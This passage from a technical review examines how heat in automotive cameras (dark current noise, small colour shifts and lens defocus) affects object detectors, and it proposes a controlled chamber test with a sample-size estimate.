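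In the *Stagioni* simulation, each watt of processing warmed the sensor by 5.5 °C. If dark current doubles every 7.2 °C, that warming would raise it by about 70%. Kodukula and colleagues propose keeping the sensor below a temperature limit that depends on the light, the exposure and the task. They expect the limit to be higher for computer vision than for photographs meant for people. To set that limit for a car, engineers would need to know how many pedestrians the detector misses at each temperature, which neither simulation shows.

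### Noise tests of recent detectors

Later detectors also lose accuracy as images get worse. Becker and colleagues applied 59 kinds of damage, at five levels each, to COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their main tests used YOLOv10, and they also ran YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR to see whether the trends held across designs. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mAP of the same four detectors fell steadily as mixed damage became more severe.

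The levels in such tests are hard to relate to a real camera. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level actually changes an image, in terms of the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). This ratio can be converted into an approximate noise level on the 0-to-255 scale:

noise level ≈ 255 / 10^(PSNR / 20)

| Type of damage | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, from a stress test | 19 | 41 | 75 |
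| White noise, from research on image quality | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| "CMOS sensor damage", from a set of camera faults | 18 | 37 | 49 |

The strongest white noise is thus only slightly stronger than the weakest Gaussian noise. The highest level that Wischow and colleagues used, 25, falls between levels 1 and 2 of the stress test. Ceccarelli and Secci added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.2 to 5 and described 5 as excessive. If both studies used the same brightness scale, that level equals the weakest noise that Wischow and colleagues added.

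By the conversion above, dark shot noise at 105 °C and full gain would also fall between levels 1 and 2 of the stress test. Level 5 is three times as strong, so results at that level would greatly overstate the harm from dark shot noise. Fixed-pattern noise that remains after correction could raise the total noise.

The effect of added noise also depends on whether testers add it before or after shrinking the image. Detectors often work on a reduced image. If software shrinks a picture from 1,920 to 640 pixels across by averaging, each new pixel combines nine old ones, and independent noise falls to a third. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) added noise before shrinking the images in its own dataset but after shrinking those from COCO. It suggests that noise added after shrinking may be more disruptive because no averaging smooths it. The two datasets also differed in other ways,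 including scene complexity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

Heat adds noise in the sensor, before any downscaling of the image, and downscaling can reduce that noise. Benchmarks that add noise to the finished image may therefore exaggerate its effect on a detector. However, downscaling doesn't help much with distant pedestrians, because it also leaves fewer pixels on them. It also doesn't remove broad patterns like the uneven dark signal that DXOMARK photographed.

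It isn't clear which kind of detector is most robust. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested detectors that search for objects named in a text prompt. Detectors based on transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, were more robust than those based on convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, unless the convolutional detectors had been fine-tuned. But in the weather tests by Mahin and Das, DETR, a transformer, was the least robust detector.

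In *Robust Onion*, larger versions of YOLO-World did better than smaller ones on COCO images that had been made coarse and blocky. The smallest version kept 14% of its mAP, and the largest kept 27%. This damage isn't sensor noise, so the result is only indirect evidence about heat. If the pattern also holds for noise, the smaller detectors that suit cars' limited computing power would be more vulnerable.

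*WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on two sets of infrared images, and noise reduced accuracy more on the set with lower original quality. This again suggests that noise from a hot car camera harms detection most in night scenes.

### Training with realistic noise

If a detector performs poorly on noisy images because it was trained without them, adding noise to the training images should help. In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) tested retraining on a related fault. They retrained a detector on images with simulated obstruction and video compression, which improved its performance by up to 35%. Retraining can help a network use weak evidence, but it can't restore evidence that the image no longer contains. When obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels in compressed images, performance still fell by up to 90%.

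Simulations of heat should add noise to the raw image, where pixel values are proportional to the light and noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Neither property holds after the image signal processor has filled in colours, smoothed the picture and brightened the shadows. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) uses raw images for this reason to test how well detectors find people as the light fades. It darkens the images and adds simulated noise from the random arrival of photons and from the electronics, which produces test images at many light levels from a limited set of photographs.

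The same approach could be extended to temperature. If S is the number of electrons from light and D the number from heat, then

hot raw value = gain × (random count with mean S + D, plus fixed pattern, plus read noise) + black level

The developer would measure D and the fixed pattern on the real sensor at several temperatures and use them to simulate a hot version of each training image. They would then pass it through the car's ISP so that black-level correction leaves realistic errors. The simulated noise should replace the noise already in the photograph, because adding it to that noise would count some of the noise twice.

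A full camera simulation could supply the starting images. Liu (2019), in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, simulated both the light from a scene and the camera, then measured how pixel size, exposure control and image processing changed AP for cars. Adding dark current to such a simulation would let engineers test a sensor at 105 °C before building it, although the results would only be as accurate as their dark current figures.

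A shortage of raw images with labelled objects limits this work. *Making the Discrete Continuous* notes that the available sets contain thousands of images, while ImageNet, a standard set of finished photographs, has a million. Researchers therefore often convert finished photographs back into approximate raw data, but the conversion can't recover everything the ISP discarded.

Some detectors now skip most of the ISP and take raw data. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) reports that, on a set of low-light photographs, two detectors did better with raw images than with images from a standard ISP or from software designed for night scenes. Varying the raw images during training improved every method that trained the image processing together with the detector. *ILLRAW* (2026) argues that many detectors said to use raw data still depend on ISP steps, and that truly raw input preserves more information about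 the light, along with the sensor's unprocessed noise.

Running a detector on raw sensor data, without an ISP, could help or harm detection when the camera is hot. The detector might learn to recognise dark-current noise that an ISP would have smeared into false texture. But it would also lose the ISP's noise reduction, so if all its training images came from cool sensors, images from a hot sensor could differ from them even more than they would for an ordinary detector.

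## Studies of colour errors and what they do to recognition

The colour change that heat causes in a sensor is probably too small to make a detector miss cars or pedestrians. Colour errors reduce accuracy in experiments, but the errors tested were mostly many times larger than those heat causes. Heat is more likely to matter where objects differ only in colour, in cameras that let in near-infrared light, and in dim scenes where the camera has set its black level wrongly.

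### Photographs with the wrong white balance

Photographers describe the colour of light by its colour temperature, the temperature in kelvin at which a glowing body would give off light of that colour. It is unrelated to the temperature of the sensor. An ordinary light bulb has a colour temperature of about 2,850 K, and midday sunlight about 5,500 K. A camera that corrects for bulb light outdoors amplifies blue too much, and the whole picture turns blue.

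In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated white-balance errors in 49,101 test photographs from ImageNet. They recoloured each photograph as if the camera's white balance had been set to 2,850, 3,800, 5,500, 6,500 or 7,500 K, in two photographic styles. The classification accuracy of six networks trained on unaltered photographs fell by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points.

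Two segmentation networks lost only 2.3 and 3.1 points of IoU in a similar test, but scores on that dataset are low to begin with, so these small drops don't show that segmentation is more robust. A third network, SegNet, fell from 20.8% to 18.0%, a relative loss of 13%.

To check their imitated colour errors, Afifi and Brown processed 518 raw photographs with camera software at the wrong settings. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 5.8 points, from 79.2% to 73.4%. It had fallen 13.6 points with imitated errors on a different set of photographs, so the imitation may exaggerate the harm.

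Training on images with altered colours removed most of this loss. AlexNet scored 78.8% on the wrongly processed images when Afifi and Brown added photographs with simulated white-balance errors to the training set, and 77.1% when they used random changes of hue, saturation and brightness, a common training technique. Training with such random changes probably already exposes a detector to larger colour shifts than heat produces.

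### Heat on the same scale

Planck's law, which describes the light from a glowing body, gives a rough way to compare these errors with heat. For red light at 600 nanometres and blue light at 450,

red / blue ∝ exp(8,000 / T)

where T is the colour temperature in kelvin. Oh and colleagues found gains of a few percent at 120 °C, largest in red, so the table assumes that red gains 5% relative to blue. The other rows are for a scene in 5,500 K sunlight.

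| Cause of the colour error | Factor by which the red-to-blue ratio changes |
|---|---|
| Sensor at 120 °C | 1.05 |
| White balance set to 6,500 K | 1.25 |
| White balance set to 7,500 K | 1.5 |
| White balance set to 3,800 K | 1.9 |
| White balance set to 2,850 K | 3.9 |

By this formula, heating the sensor to 120 °C has about the same effect as setting the white balance wrong by 180 K. The smallest white balance error in the experiment was 1,000 K.

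Afifi and Brown give only the average loss of accuracy over all settings. If accuracy fell in proportion to the logarithm of the colour change, the hot sensor would lower the accuracy of the ImageNet networks by about one percentage point, and that of AlexNet by about half a point in the test with real camera processing. The actual loss is probably smaller, because ordinary photographs already vary in colour by at least as much as the hot sensor changes it, and the change of photographic style may have caused part of the measured loss.

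### How well networks recognise objects without colour

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, made much larger changes to the same ImageNet photographs, such as removing all colour or setting one component of the image to zero. These are the results for a ResNet, a widely used type of classifier.

| Change to the image | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
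| None | 78.3% |
| Random noise in the colours only | 76.8% |
| Colours limited to those a newspaper can print | 71.6% |
| All colour removed | 67.4% |
| Red-difference component set to zero, leaving a cyan tint | 39.4% |
| Red and green set to zero, leaving only blue | 18.6% |

The network still recognised most objects in greyscale, so it must have relied mainly on shape, texture and brightness. Without colour, the accuracy of a newer network, an EfficientNet trained partly on unlabelled images, fell only from 86.8% to 80.9%.

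A strong tint reduced accuracy far more than removing colour did, so accuracy on tinted images can be lower than on greyscale ones. De and Pedersen found that networks often mistook the blue images for underwater subjects such as jellyfish, or for night scenes. However, a 5% change is much smaller than any of these distortions, and De and Pedersen leave minor colour changes to future work.

### Tests on driving images

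In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) tested car detection, which is closer to an automotive camera's task than classifying photographs. They trained Faster R-CNN on 2,975 computer-generated street scenes and tested it on real ones from KITTI. Adding a copy of every training image with randomly shifted colours raised AP for cars from 54.6% to 58.6%. Adding copies with sensor noise instead raised it by the same amount, and copies with blur raised it to 59.7%.

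The gain shows that colour variety in training can help a detector cope with an unfamiliar camera, but it doesn't measure how much a tint harms a detector that is already trained. Carlson and colleagues don't give the size of their colour shifts. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, because the copies doubled the number of images while the number of passes through them stayed the same. But extra copies don't always help. In a larger test, copies with simple Gaussian noise lowered AP by 1.3 points.

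Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected sensor faults, including a tint, into Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system that combines cameras with a laser scanner. They ran 100 simulated scenarios per fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted a safety violation, such as a collision, running a red light or blocking other traffic, only if the car drove the same scenario safely without the fault.

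| Camera fault | Average number of safety violations |
|---|---|
| Colour noise from a faulty image processor | 33.3 |
| Blur | 25.0 |
| White-balance shift | 9.4 |

The white-balance shift caused violations only at traffic lights. With a light red tint, Apollo misclassified a green light as red and stopped at the junction. It also misclassified a yellow light as green when the tint was light yellow, and drove through.

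These results probably overstate the effect of a hot sensor's tint. Tian and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the most dangerous version of each fault, and they don't state how strong the tints were. Oh and colleagues found the tint from heat hard to see. But Apollo's laser scanner could find obstacles that the camera missed, so the lack of collisions doesn't prove that a car with only cameras would be safe.

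Software published by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* makes a more direct test possible. It adds camera faults, including white-balance errors, to recorded drives at four levels of severity. The paper illustrates the faults with example images but doesn't measure a detector's accuracy. Adding a level that matches the change measured at 120 °C would fill the gap that De and Pedersen left.

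### Where colour decides and where shape does

In *Colors challenges in navigating autonomous vehicles*, Wueller lists driving tasks that depend on colour. The camera has more information besides colour for some of these tasks than for others.

| Object | What colour tells the car | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Whether to stop | Position of the lit lamp, if the housing is visible |
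| Vehicle lights at night | Whether a vehicle faces towards or away from the camera | Movement, brightness |
| Road sign | Type of sign or road | Shape, symbols, text |
| Lane markings at roadworks | Which set of lines applies | Often none |
| Pedestrian or car | Little, though a red jacket stands out against green | Outline, size, movement |

By day, a camera image usually shows which lamp of a traffic light is lit. *TigAug* (2025), a method for making test images of traffic lights, therefore flips a light upside down when changing it from red to green, so that the red lamp's position stays at the top. Wueller points out that at night the housing may be invisible from a distance, leaving only the colour to identify the signal.

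Even then, a 5% change in the red-to-green ratio is small compared with the difference between the lamps. Suppose a red lamp gives 200 units in the red channel and 40 in the green, a ratio of 5, and a green lamp gives 40 and 180, a ratio of 0.22. Heat would raise the green lamp's ratio to 0.23. Yellow is closer to red, so the change might alter the output of a detector that already scored those two colours almost equally.

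Lane markings leave less room for colour error. In Germany, temporary yellow lines at roadworks overrule the permanent white ones, which stay on the road. White paint reflects all colours about equally, while yellow paint might reflect only a third as much blue as red, so a 5% shift wouldn't make one look like the other. Low sun has a larger effect. By the formula above, a change in colour temperature from 5,500 to 3,500 K more than doubles the red-to-blue ratio, which makes white lines look yellow or orange. Software that can handle this change should also handle the smaller tint from a hot sensor.

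Many car cameras separate colours less well than a Bayer sensor does. RCCC sensors let machine-vision systems recognise red objects, according to onsemi, but they have no separate blue channel. If white paint gives 100 units each of red, green and blue light, and yellow paint gives 100, 85 and 30, then red makes up 33% of the clear pixel's signal for white and 47% for yellow. The two paints therefore differ by a factor of 1.4 on an RCCC sensor, compared with 3.3 for the red-to-blue ratio on a Bayer sensor. A tint of a few percent takes up more of the difference between the paints on the RCCC sensor, though still not most of it.

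Thermal noise is likely to disturb colour more than the change in sensitivity does. Some software recognises signs by each colour's share of the total, for example

r = R / (R + G + B)

*Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025), which uses this method for traffic signs, warns that small errors can strongly change the result for colours near grey. In a bright grey area with 200 units per channel, an error of 6 units in red moves r from 0.333 to 0.340. In a dark grey area with 20 units per channel, the same error moves r to 0.394, and the area looks reddish.

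### Cameras that also see near-infrared

The figure of 5% assumes a filter that blocks infrared. Wueller notes that many car cameras are sensitive to infrared, and some makers want this sensitivity for low light. TechInsights' *onsemi AR0823AT, 1/1.8″ Format, 8.3MP Resolution, 2.1μm Pixel Pitch* gives that automotive sensor's quantum efficiency as 56% at 850 nanometres and 36% at 940. The sensors that Oh and colleagues heated gained 46% at 940 nanometres. The AR0823AT would probably gain somewhat less because it already absorbs much of this light.

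The colour filters over the pixels hardly block near-infrared light at these wavelengths, so this light adds a similar signal to red, green and blue and makes colours paler. Suppose a red sign gives 90 units in the red channel and 20 in the green from visible light, and near-infrared adds 30 to both. The ratio of red to green is then 120/50, or 2.4. If heat increases the near-infrared part by 30%, to 39 units, the ratio falls to 129/59, or about 2.2.

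| Camera | Red channel | Green channel | Red / green |
|---|---|---|---|
| With infrared filter | 90 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Without filter, cool | 120 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Without filter, hot | 129 | 59 | 2.2 |

In this example, heat reduces the ratio by 9%, but leaving out the filter has already cut it nearly in half. A detector trained on images from the same camera will have learned the paler colours. The change from heat is harder to learn because it depends on the object. Leaves reflect much more near-infrared than most road surfaces, so a tree changes colour more than the road beside it, and no single set of white-balance gains corrects both.

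Colour errors are less likely to harm recognition in cameras that watch the driver. *Color correction for RGB sensors with dual-band filters for in-cabin imaging applications* (Skorka, Kane and Ispasoiu, 2019) recommends a filter that passes both visible and near-infrared light, with a colour matrix tuned for the two together, where accurate colour is a secondary concern. Heat would upset the balance between the two bands. But under a 940-nanometre lamp at night, the hot sensor would also collect more light from the driver's face, partly offsetting the added noise.

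### Tints in dim scenes

In low light, a wrong black level can shift colours far more than the change in sensitivity does. The sensor that DXOMARK heated to 115 °C subtracted about 6 electrons too many. The table shows the effect of this error on a surface that gives twice as much signal in green as in red.

| Electrons from light, green and red | After subtraction | Loss of red relative to green |
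|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 | 994 and 494 | 0.6% |
| 100 and 50 | 94 and 44 | 6% |
| 20 and 10 | 14 and 4 | 43% |

If green is taken as 540 nanometres, Planck's law implies that the 2,850 K setting in sunlight lowers red relative to green by about 36%. A hot sensor's colour error in deep shadow can therefore be as large as the strongest one Afifi and Brown tested, although theirs affected the whole picture.

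At 115 °C, noise of about 11 electrons would hide this tint in a single pixel. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the random noise to about 1 electron but leaves the 6-electron error unchanged, so the tint becomes visible once the image processor or the detector combines neighbouring pixels. It mostly affects dark clothing, road surfaces and background, which a detector recognises mainly by shape. Traffic lights and reflective signs are usually bright enough to be unaffected, but faint lane markings at roadworks may not be.

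Automatic white balance can't reliably repair such errors. A simple method, grey-world, assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and scales each colour channel so that the three averages match. This corrects a uniform gain of 5% in red, but not an offset, or a tint that covers only part of the picture. Suppose that uneven heating raises red from 100 to 110 in the left half of a grey image but not in the right. The average is 105, so the camera multiplies red by 0.95. Red is then still too high in the left half, at about 105, and is now too low in the right half, at about 95.

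The white-balance gains are also often biased at night because the camera has difficulty measuring the illumination in low light (*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling*, 2025). Correcting the finished image helps only partly, since the image processor has already changed brightness and colour in ways that simple multiplication can't undo. Afifi and Brown got poor results when they applied grey-world to finished images. A more flexible correction, based on example images, raised AlexNet's score from 73.4% to 77.2%, still 2 points below its score on correctly balanced photographs. Both methods apply one colour transformation to the whole image, so neither can remove a tint that varies across it. To remove such a tint, the camera has to subtract the right dark level at each position before it adjusts the white balance.

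## Tests with real cameras: heat, focus and detection

Heat can put a car camera out of focus, and a detector then misses more of the distant objects, usually without raising many more false alarms. Engineers have measured how much sharpness a hot lens loses and, separately, how many objects a detector misses when the sensor is at the wrong distance from the lens. No published test appears to have heated a colour camera and counted a detector's hits, misses and false alarms at each temperature. Such a test would need about 780 labelled objects to reveal a fall in recall from 95% to 93%.

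### How heat moves the focus

Most car cameras have a fixed focus. The manufacturer sets the distance between lens and sensor in the factory, and nothing adjusts it afterwards. When the camera warms up, the barrel and mount that hold the lens expand, so the lens moves away from the sensor. The focal length changes too, because the lens itself expands and its refractive index, which determines how strongly it bends light, changes with temperature. For a single thin lens,

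change in focal length = f × ΔT × (α − β / (n − 1))

where f is the focal length, ΔT the warming, α the expansion per degree, n the refractive index and β the change in n per degree. In glass, α and β are small and nearly cancel out. In plastic, α is about ten times as large and β is negative, so the two effects add up.

The table uses typical material values for a lens with a focal length of 6 millimetres in a plastic holder 10 millimetres long, warmed by 60 °C.

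| Lens material | Longer focal length | Longer holder | Focus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.4 µm | 30 µm | 30 µm, sensor too far away |
| Plastic | 97 µm | 30 µm | 67 µm, sensor too close |

The two errors have opposite signs, so designers can combine materials to make them partly cancel. The plastic holder alone causes enough defocus to matter, and *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018) describes this defocus as a central validation question for every camera maker.

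A focus error spreads each point of light into a disc whose diameter is roughly the error divided by the lens's f-number. At f/1.6, an error of 30 micrometres gives a disc 19 micrometres wide, which spans about 6 pixels on a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels and about 9 on one with 2.1-micrometre pixels.

Real lenses have several elements, and their makers try to compensate for heat. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023) simulated a lens from a production car camera at 85 °C and then heated ten samples on a measuring bench. The position of best focus shifted, and the MTF changed by about 10% at 60 line pairs per millimetre, where each pair spans about 6 pixels on a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels. If the lens started in perfect focus and the whole change came from defocus, a 10% loss at f/1.6 would correspond to a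 focus error of about 8 micrometres.

The simulation also showed astigmatism and coma, errors that smear a point into a line or a comet shape. They imply that the lens had deformed unevenly and that at least one element had tilted, so moving the sensor back to the best focus would not fully restore the picture.

A complete camera may do worse than its lens alone. Ben Mrad (2025), in *Maintaining Image Quality in High-Resolution Automotive Cameras from -40°C to +105°C*, reports that the performance of an 8-megapixel camera with a glass lens and 2.1-micrometre pixels drops rapidly at around 60 to 65 °C. The windscreen of the parked Cadillac in Colorado was hotter than that. Ben Mrad heads Sheba Microsystems, which sells a tiny motor that compensates by moving the sensor along the optical axis as the temperature changes. In the company's tests from −40 to +120 °C, which did not measure detection,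 a camera with this motor stayed sharper than a fixed-focus camera with the same sensor and lens.

### What remains after the camera cools

Repeated heating and cooling strains the joints between materials that expand by different amounts. If a joint slips or slowly deforms, the lens stays in a new position after the camera cools, and the focus may not fully recover.

Kühn, Pandey and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of package design of optic modules for automotive cameras*, distinguish two kinds of lasting damage: movement of the sensor relative to the focal plane and shifts of the elements inside the lens. They aged camera parts with vibration and with temperature cycles, and found that the contribution from vibration was negligible. Years of daily heating and cooling should therefore affect a camera's focus more than rough roads do.

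Temperature cycles may still not matter much. In *VALISENS*, a project on sharing sensor data between cars and roadside equipment, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) put car cameras through the temperature cycles of LV124, a German carmakers' test standard. These initial tests showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness or change in calibration. This is compatible with the earlier result, because temperature cycling can do more damage than vibration and still do little. Different camera designs could also explain the contrast.

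Neither result rules out temporary blur, because a camera that loses focus at 85 °C can recover overnight, before engineers examine it at room temperature.

### What a defocused camera misses

In *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a modern car camera so that they could change its focus by moving the sensor relative to the lens. They photographed a static scene with people, bicycles and cars, moving the camera closer in steps from 100 metres to 2 metres. At each distance they took pictures at nine focus settings from +30 to −50 micrometres. Because the camera itself produced the blur, the pictures included the effects of flaws in its lens, which a simple blur filter leaves out.

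The team labelled the objects in the pictures taken at the zero setting, then ran several pre-trained detectors, mostly convolutional networks, on all the pictures. Precision stayed close to 1.0 for several of them, so performance fell mainly because they missed objects.

| Distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 m | Large and small models coped well with defocus |
| 60 m | Acceptable when the defocus was small |
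| Beyond 60 m | Recall below 0.5 |
| 100 m | One object found, or none |

Distance matters because the blur disc stays the same size in the image while the object shrinks. With the lens described above and 3-micrometre pixels, a defocus of 50 micrometres makes a disc about 10 pixels wide. A person half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 20 metres, 25 at 40 metres, 17 at 60 metres and 10 at 100 metres, where the blur is as wide as the person. But the detectors found almost nothing at 100 metres, so in many of those pictures the objects were probably too small to detect even without blur.

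Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, also found that blur harms the detection of small objects most. They tested six detectors on raw images of pedestrians and cars up to 100 metres away, and blur affected some more than others. The relationship between blur and detection was more complex than earlier work had suggested, partly because a real lens focuses on a curved surface while the sensor is flat. A focus shift that blurs the centre of the picture can sharpen its edges, so the harm depends on where in the picture the pedestrian is.

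None of these detection tests used heat. Pandey and colleagues heated ten lenses in 2023, and the lenses lost about as much contrast as they would from a focus error of 8 micrometres. That is less than one step in the 2025 test, if its nine settings were evenly spaced. In simulations by Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAS 1.1*, the detector Align DETR remained robust up to 20 micrometres of defocus in either direction. Training on defocused images recovered the accuracy lost at larger errors. A hot lens alone would therefore probably cause few missed detections of nearby objects. An uncompensated plastic holder, with a focus error of 30 micrometres, could cause more, especially at 60 metres and beyond.

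### Broken lenses, leaves and dust

Wan and colleagues measured object detection with damaged cameras on public roads. Mean average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.28 as the lens's condition worsened, but heat did not cause the damage.

| Lens | Samples | mAP | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Broken | 50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. With only 50 to 60 samples per condition, chance could explain part of the gap between the clear and the broken lens. The leaf has a much larger effect, but it hides objects completely. Heat leaves them visible but grainy and blurred, so these figures can't replace a thermal test.

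The same project trained a network to recognise when a camera is affected by bad weather, dirt, ice, fogging or permanent sensor faults, and the best version was right 97% of the time. Noise from a hot sensor fits none of these categories because it disappears when the camera cools, so this kind of monitor might miss it or mistake it for a permanent fault.

In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) study how large and dark a blemish must be before the factory should scrap the camera. Blemishes are the shadows that dust trapped on a sensor leaves in the picture. The limit should keep bad cameras out of cars without wasting good ones. Because clean rooms make real blemishes rare, the team, from the parts maker Valeo and the technical university in Ingolstadt, added artificial ones to public driving images and tested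 a detector on the altered images.

Carmakers could use detection results at several temperatures to set limits for heat in the same way. For example, they could limit the loss of MTF or replace the 25-decibel target for hot sensors with a limit based on those results.

### Infrared detectors in cold and hot climates

*Temperature Effect on Thermal Imaging and Deep Learning Detection Models* (Huangfu, Campbell and Habibi, 2022) relates temperature to detection, but for cameras that record heat radiation instead of visible light. The researchers used two sets of infrared street images, one from McMaster University in Canada for a cold climate and one from the camera maker FLIR for a tropical climate, and trained a YOLO-based detector on each.

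Detection was better in the cold. Skin at about 33 °C stands out against a road at 0 °C but hardly against one at 35 °C. The two detectors trained on images from a single climate each did much worse on images from the other, and a third detector trained on both sets beat them on every measure.

The temperature in this study is the ambient temperature, not the sensor's. The two sets may also differ in their cameras, streets and labelling, so climate may not explain the whole gap. For colour cameras, the result indirectly supports adding images taken in hot conditions to the training set.

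An infrared camera could partly back up a colour camera that is hot and noisy at night. On night images from a roadside platform, Wan and colleagues measured an average precision (AP) of 49.9% with colour alone and 53.3% with both cameras. By day, the combination did slightly worse than colour alone, at 59.9% against 63.0%. On a hot evening, warm roads would reduce the infrared camera's contrast while the colour camera's images were also noisy.

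### The closest test used simulated heat

A group at Duke University has come closest to counting correct detections and false alarms at high temperature. In *Impact of circuit-level non-idealities on vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2017) combined ordinary images with statistical models of hot and ageing circuits to create difficult test cases. In a university article, *Accelerating self-driving car innovation*, Allf (2018) reports that a driving system struggled to identify stop signs in such images.

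In *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yu and Li trained a stop-sign detector on ordinary images, then tested it on 164,000 images that a physical model had altered to imitate high temperature. It found 93.64% of the signs and had a false-positive rate of 0.055%. Without matching figures for room temperature, we can't tell how many of the missed signs were due to heat.

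Their main aim was to make such tests cheaper. They trained one neural network to turn a normal image into a hot one and a second to turn it back, which forces the first to preserve the scene. With 2,000 images from the physical model and 162,000 from the network, they measured a false-positive rate of 0.037%, about a third too low. With the 2,000 images alone, they measured a rate of zero. If each of those images offered one chance of a false alarm, the set would produce about one false alarm on average and none about a third of the time.

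Yu and colleagues justified simulation by arguing that such cases "cannot be easily captured by physical experiments". That is true of circuits that take years to age, but less true of heat. Image Engineering's *iQ-Climate Chamber* holds a camera at any temperature from −30 to 120 °C, to within 0.3 °C, while the camera photographs a target outside through a side window. Habit may be a bigger obstacle to such tests. Balonek's *Innovative Test Method for Validating Image Quality Performance of Automotive Lenses* (2020) describes tests of whether a camera works and survives as relatively straightforward in an ordinary chamber, and contrasts them with tests of image quality over the temperature range.

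### How to run a direct test

A direct test would photograph the same objects with the same camera while only the temperature changed. These settings would cover the main questions:

| What changes | Settings | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Junction temperature | 25, 60, 85, 105 °C, then 25 °C again | Where detection starts to fall, and whether it recovers |
| Heated part | Sensor alone, whole camera | Harm from noise, and from noise and defocus together |
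| Light | Daylight, dusk, headlamps only | Dependence on exposure and gain |
| Image processing | ISP corrections on, off | How much the corrections help |

Experimenters have to record the temperature of the sensor itself, because it can be much hotter than the surrounding air. In *Validating the Local Volume Mapper acquisition and guiding hardware* (2022), the sensor of a bare astronomical camera reached about 75 °C in a 20 °C room. Better cooling brackets lowered the sensor temperature to 49 °C and cut the dark current from 300 to 21 electrons per second at the same room temperature.

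Researchers could heat the sensor alone using the method from *Determining Image Sensor Temperature Using Dark Current* (2019), which attached small sensors to metal fingers on a Peltier plate, an electrically controlled heater and cooler. A thermometer sat on the back of the metal, directly behind the chip. In a complete camera, some heat would still reach the lens, so each picture should include a sharp slanted edge for measuring focus. *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance* (Geever, Brophy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated chart that combines such an edge with people, cars and cyclists of different sizes. A printed version of this chart would suit the chamber.

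The chamber's window can distort the picture, so the camera must also take the cool pictures through it. A later test could add a windscreen, since *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield* simulated one deformed by heat and found significant changes in image quality.

At each light level, the exposure and gain should stay at the values set when the camera was cool. Otherwise the automatic control might change them in response to the extra dark charge, and the test would mix the effect of that charge with the effect of the new settings. Saving the raw images would let the experimenters process each one with the ISP corrections on and off, so both versions would start with the same noise.

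The computer that runs the detector should stay outside the chamber, so that the test measures only how heat affects the camera. In a car, heat can also affect the computer. A hot processor slows down to avoid damage, which can make the detector skip frames and miss objects even when the images are perfect. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) calculates this slowdown for an assumed robot chip. With a workload limit tuned for air at 45 °C, the chip slowed down for 16% of the mission at 50 °C and for 31% at 55 °C.

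People should label the objects once, in pictures taken with the camera cool and in focus, because a pedestrian that both the labeller and the detector overlooked in a noisy picture would not be counted as a miss. The detector should then run at a fixed confidence threshold, as it would in a car. The experimenters should publish the detector's confidence scores along with its recall and false alarms at that threshold, so that others can calculate the results at different thresholds.

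### How many objects the test needs

Suppose the detector finds 95% of the objects when the camera is cool. In the hot pictures, it loses 3% of all objects and gains 1% that it had missed, leaving 93%. It can gain objects because random noise sometimes raises an object's score just above the detection threshold.

Objects that the detector finds both times, or misses both times, reveal nothing about a difference. The required number therefore depends on the share of objects whose result changes, d, and on the net loss, e:

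number of objects = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − e²))² / e²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here d is 0.04 and e is 0.02, so the test needs about 780 objects. On average, 23 of them would disappear and 8 would appear. If heat made no difference, the 31 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

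| Recall, cool to hot | Lost | Gained | Objects needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 95% to 93% | 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 95% to 93% | 5% | 3% | 1,570 |
| 95% to 94% | 2% | 1% | 2,350 |

Photographing the same objects at both temperatures saves a lot of work. If the hot and cool pictures showed different objects, detecting the fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 objects at each temperature.

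The formula assumes independent objects, but objects in one picture share the same light and background. If each scene held five objects and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 1,100 objects instead of 780. Repeated pictures of one object don't count as new objects either, though they help separate random noise from a fixed pattern. The second round at 25 °C shows how many results change without heat, and the loss in the hot pictures has to be distinguishable from those changes.

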